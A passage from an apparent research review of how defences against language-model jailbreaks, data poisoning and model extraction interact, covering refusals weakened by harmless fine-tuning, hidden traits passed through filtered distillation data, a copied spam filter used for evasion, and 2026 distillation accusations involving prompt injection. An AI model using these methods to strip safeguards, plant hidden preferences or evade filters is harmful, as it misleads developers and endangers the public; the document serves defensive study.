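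The safety scores are also incomplete because the unsafe questions were plainly worded. Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM mainly target prompts that an attacker has altered to get past a model's refusals, so the table may understate how much protection these defences give against such attacks.

None of these results shows that a jailbreak defence makes a model easier to poison or copy. Losses of usefulness are also easier to notice, since customers will complain if a service refuses two thirds of their requests but are unlikely to notice that private data has become easier to extract. Meng and colleagues blur the distinction between usefulness and safety by counting needless refusals as a safety risk. Before exclusions, 21 of their 192 comparisons measured these refusals.

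### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can make a language model easier to misuse even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) credits this finding to Qi and colleagues (2023). The largest recent test is in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), for which Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data sets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model obeyed rose by at least 10 percentage points.

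Most versions used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After LoRA training on general instructions or coding tasks, it complied with 34% to 59%, and when all the weights were trained, it complied with 53% to 84%. As few as 1,600 examples could be enough to make the model comply more often.

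In Cao and colleagues' tests, training on maths or medical questions usually did little harm, but maths problems weakened refusals in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. The same maths data did not much weaken refusals in Llama-3.1-8B in those tests, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that it caused substantial safety losses in that model and in Gemma-2-2B. The training settings or safety tests may explain the difference. A developer can't assume that a data set is safe because it covers a harmless subject.

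The fine-tuned models may no longer have been able to tell which requests were harmful, or they may have recognised them and answered anyway. To find out, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured the separation between the two groups of probe scores as

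$$d'=\frac{\text{mean for harmful requests}-\text{mean for harmless requests}}{\text{spread within the groups}}.$$

At the end of the user's request, every version kept at least 97% of the original separation, including one that obeyed 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. So the weakened versions still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it had less influence on their answers. A defender might be able to build a monitor that reads this information, but Cao and colleagues did not test one, and an attacker might find prompts that evade it.

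*Safety Offset Learning* describes earlier work in which researchers weakened a model's safety by training it on existing harmless examples, selected because they resembled harmful ones in the model's internal activity. If a poisoner used such examples, a filter for harmful content would have nothing to remove. Wang and Luan note that training on harmful examples also makes a model more susceptible to jailbreaks, so poisoning can make evasion easier.

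Fine-tuning on clean data removed backdoors from small image classifiers, but in a language model it might also weaken refusals, which would put the two defences in conflict. This is a prediction, because Cao and colleagues didn't study backdoors. A developer could test it by measuring refusals before and after fine-tuning.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and it can transfer more than the skill the developer wants. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the procedure:

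1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Remove every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal. It now says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to share a starting model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ describe how the answers to the number prompts respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its answers and the teacher's, its weights move by

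$$\Delta_S=\eta J^\top J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever the prompts are about, but this doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer. The calculation no longer applies if the student starts from different weights. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between unrelated models.

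Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting model makes transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. They used small models from the Pythia family and counted how many students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every control student did. With a shared starting model, 97% did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, and the median increase was less than one percentage point.

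The difference mostly disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished lists of numbers. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Using only the teacher's most likely words did not prevent this and could strengthen it. A provider that reveals only its model's top few probabilities to hinder extraction may therefore still pass on the model's traits.

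Nief and colleagues consider the transfer of hidden traits through number lists fragile. Training one Qwen model raised the share of its answers that mentioned wolves from 9% to 50% when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but the share was only 13% without those instructions. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so calling the effect an artifact would go too far, but these results suggest that hidden traits in number lists are an unreliable way to attack a model.

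Ordinary text is a more serious problem. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model with a hidden preference write short answers to everyday questions, then removed every answer that visibly expressed it. Student models from other families still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers. None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped this, not even rewriting every answer with another model. Audits of the trained students sometimes revealed the attack.

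*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports that a trait can transfer to unrelated models, here through sets of preferred and rejected answers that researchers had selected to favour it. Its method, SALVE, can recover a written description of the hidden trait from the data, which might help a developer check a data set before using it.

These results link distillation to poisoning, because the student's developer trains on data that someone else's model generated. In Draganov and colleagues' main experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher, and the effect weakened as their share fell. A teacher in distillation generates all the answers, whereas an outsider who can add only a few records would struggle to reach a high share.

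A model's owner could use this against someone who copies it without permission, much as HoneypotNet plants a backdoor in stolen image classifiers. A developer who distils a model with permission would face the same risk if the teacher had a hidden flaw. A poisoning filter that looks only for suspicious content would not protect the copier or the developer.

### The missing joint test

No published test from 2026 appears to cover jailbreaks, poisoning and extraction on the same language model. Li, Liu and colleagues came closest in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), where they paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning. They found that a defence designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. But they excluded prompt-only attacks, so they didn't test ordinary jailbreaks.

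Jailbreak tests have the opposite gap. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) excludes poisoned data and altered weights. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier evaluations for relying on a single score and proposes 14 measures for attacks, defences and automated judges. But it assumes that the attacker can't reach the training data or fine-tune the model, so all 14 concern only jailbreaks.

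*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) covers several categories of threat, but most of its targets are simple programs that repeat the prompt, not real language models. Its design also can't separate an interaction between two defences from the sum of their individual effects.

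## Evidence from deployed systems

Researchers have measured most conflicts between defences on models they trained for their experiments. There is less evidence from systems that companies run. It includes attackers who used model theft to help with evasion, or the reverse, but it seldom shows what a company lost by defending against each threat separately.

### The copied spam filter

Proofpoint sells software that screens companies' email. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security copied part of its spam filter and used the copy to get malicious emails past the original. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as an exercise because researchers, not criminals, carried it out.

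The filter gave each email several scores and left them in the header, the technical information sent with a message. The researchers sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores, and trained a small neural network to predict one of them from an email's words. They studied this copy offline to learn which words raised or lowered the score, then used what they learned to write malicious emails that the real filter rated as safer. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official record of the vulnerability, describes the same sequence.

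MITRE and Proofpoint disagree about how much the attack achieved. MITRE says the emails bypassed the live system. Proofpoint replied in *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the copied score was an interim value that its product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the engine producing it played no part in detecting viruses or malware. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, which Proofpoint said made it immune to this kind of copying. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, a low severity.

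Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but an attacker who improves one score won't necessarily get past a filter that uses several. Neither account gives the share of malicious emails that got through, so the case shows that a copy of a model can help someone attack a commercial product, but not how reliably.

Nobody tested other defences on this filter, but the steps of the attack suggest how each would have done:

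| Defence | Effect on the copying | Effect on the evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the scores | Much harder, though an attacker might still learn from which emails arrived | Harder, because the copy would be worse |
| Limiting queries | Slower, but a mail filter must accept messages from strangers | Slower, for the same reason |
| Watermark or fingerprint | None | None, since the copy stayed with the researchers and Proofpoint couldn't have tested it |
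| Adversarial training | None intended | Some of the emails might have failed |
| Data cleaning or backdoor removal | None | None, since the researchers didn't touch the training data |

Hiding the scores looks like the best choice, and Proofpoint told customers they could remove them from the headers without making the product less effective. But a team responsible only for evasion might never have looked at the headers, and a team responsible only for theft might have decided that a rough copy of one spam score had no commercial value.

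Constant updating also makes a copy go out of date, but if a filter updates itself by learning from the mail it receives, senders can try to poison it. Proofpoint doesn't explain what data its newer engine learns from. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, another case in ATLAS, in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and a group of users fed it abusive messages until it repeated them to other people. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of its launch.

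The way people classify such cases can also hide the connection between threats. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Proofpoint case only as an adversarial example, so anyone searching there for model theft would miss it.

### Exercises and real attacks

ATLAS contains other exercises in which a copied or stolen model led to evasion. Researchers at Berkeley copied commercial translation services through their public websites, then used the copies to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran change particular words, drop sentences or produce vulgar text. A team at Kaspersky used one of the company's malware detectors to label a collection of files, trained a substitute on the labels, and disguised malware to fool the substitute. Most of the disguised files also fooled the original detector.

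Microsoft's own security testers attacked an internal service differently. They logged in with a valid account, then found and copied the model file and its training data. They used these to prepare adversarial examples offline, which then worked on the live service. Stricter access to the files might have prevented the theft, but distorting the service's answers would not have, because the testers didn't need the answers to get the model.

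Criminals have also done serious damage with evasion alone. In one ATLAS case, two people in China bought face photographs on the black market, turned them into moving video, and used the video to pass a tax office's facial recognition check. They issued false invoices and collected $77 million. Poisoning has also occurred on its own. An unknown person uploaded altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that security companies use to share suspicious files. Several companies began classifying the samples as ransomware, although most of the samples wouldn't run.

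A specialist in evasion could have dealt with the tax fraud without knowing anything about poisoning or theft. These cases therefore somewhat support specialisation. But they can't show how common combined attacks are, because researchers publish their exercises, while criminals and their victims often have reasons not to disclose attacks.

### Accusations of large-scale distillation

The most extensive claims about theft from deployed models concern language models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of training their models on answers from the company's model Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. It said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network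 addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

These figures come to roughly 700 exchanges per account, far fewer than the 30,000 or more queries that many experiments on image classifiers gave a single thief. A per-account cap low enough to stop this copying could therefore also affect ordinary customers. Anthropic instead looks for coordinated accounts that send many similar requests. This is also difficult, because the resellers who supplied access mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

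Other American companies made similar claims. In a February letter to a congressional committee, OpenAI said it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). Google described an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

The US government took up the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, alleged in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaking techniques" to extract American models' capabilities. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes the memo.

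In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

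If these accounts are right, evasion helped theft, the reverse of the Proofpoint case. The agencies also say that MiniMax used prompt injection to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, respond as if it were a MiniMax product. A defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection might therefore make some copying harder. It is unclear how much harder, because Anthropic's figures count accounts and exchanges, not successful jailbreaks, and a copier can learn a great deal from answers to ordinary questions.

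The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. This could also affect honest customers, as could the altered answers tested on image classifiers. The agencies also report that copiers look for such countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make its answers less useful for copying without harming legitimate customers, but gives no results.

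#### China's reply

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", and that four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. In July, the ministry had already said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

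The two sides agree that distillation itself is legitimate. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", and the three agencies also accept that it is legitimate and useful in research. They object that the Chinese companies broke the terms of service, got around regional restrictions and hid who they were, so saying that distillation is standard doesn't answer them. Whether American companies are consistent is a separate question. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that they face lawsuits for allegedly training on other people's copyrighted work without permission.

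Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). This makes it harder to dismiss the whole matter as an invention, but it does not prove the use of fraudulent accounts or the quantities that Anthropic and the agencies allege.

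#### Whether the copies lost their safeguards

Anthropic argues that models made this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using the original to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. ASIS International reports that the White House memo also raised the issue of security protocols being removed from copies. If they are right, theft harms the public more than the owner, because a copy could give anyone the original's dangerous abilities without its refusals.

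The claim is plausible, because someone who collects answers about programming gets few examples of refusals, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the refusals a model already has. But Anthropic reports no measurements of the copies. A convincing test would give the same harmful requests to the original, the alleged copy and a similar model built without distillation. If the last two complied equally often, the cause might be that their developers put less effort into safety training.

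### What practitioners report

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Some expected their machine learning platform suppliers to handle security, which divides responsibility between companies as well as within them.

Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers and found that they had trouble judging the risk of attacks, and that their employers' structures and goals favoured other work. This suggests that many companies had no separate defence programmes to integrate, and that their first problem was a lack of time or authority to defend the model at all.

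Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners about how they used AI and compared the answers with the six attacks that researchers study most. Each attack was possible in some real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more information than they usually would. The findings partly support the claim that deployed models face several threats, and they give a reason to discount laboratory results that depend on a well-informed attacker.

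All three studies predate the language-model services of 2026, so they are weak evidence of which attacks companies meet now. Published research also provides little evidence about current defences. Zhang cites a review whose authors knew of no industry defences against several kinds of model extraction, though companies may just be keeping their defences secret.

### Four kinds of cost

Defending against each threat separately could harm a company in four ways. One defence could weaken another. A test that covers only one threat could give false assurance. Two teams could duplicate work, and the company could overlook a measure that helps against several threats.

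| Cost | Figures from experiments | Figures from the deployed systems above |
|---|---|---|
| Lost protection | Yes, such as the robust accuracy lost to pruning | None |
| False assurance | Yes, such as the digit classifier that resisted direct attacks better than attacks prepared on a copy | None |
| Duplicated effort | None | None |
| Missed shared benefits | Yes, such as the results of PUD, the repair method that worked against both backdoors and evasion | None |

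The evidence is strongest for lost protection, where experimenters have compared each defence alone with the combination. The Proofpoint case fits better as a missed shared benefit, because removing the scores would have hindered both the copying and the evasion, and no defence there damaged another. Cases of false assurance would be hard to count, because a company that trusts a narrow test may not discover its mistake until someone attacks.

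Separate teams could duplicate work if one searched customers' queries for signs of extraction while another searched the same records for attempts at evasion. MITRE lists limiting queries and hiding details of a model's answers as measures against both, but gives no figures for how well either works or what a company would save by managing them together. Some duplication may be worthwhile, since a second team can notice what the first one missed.

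Many of the measures that defend against more than one kind of attack are ordinary computer security. In 2020, a misconfigured server let an outside researcher register an account with the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The researcher found passwords and keys there that gave access to the company's cloud storage, including 70,000 video samples. MITRE notes that someone with access to training data could also make a model misclassify images. Proper access control would have protected Clearview against both theft and poisoning, and a security team could have provided it without expertise in machine learning.

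None of these studies or cases compares a company that runs one programme for all three threats with one that runs three separate programmes. A fair comparison would give both arrangements similar models and the same budget, then have the same outside testers try evasion, poisoning and theft, separately and in combination. It would record staff time as well as successful attacks. Counting incidents at existing companies could mislead, because those with a joint programme may have more money, attract more attackers or be better at noticing attacks.
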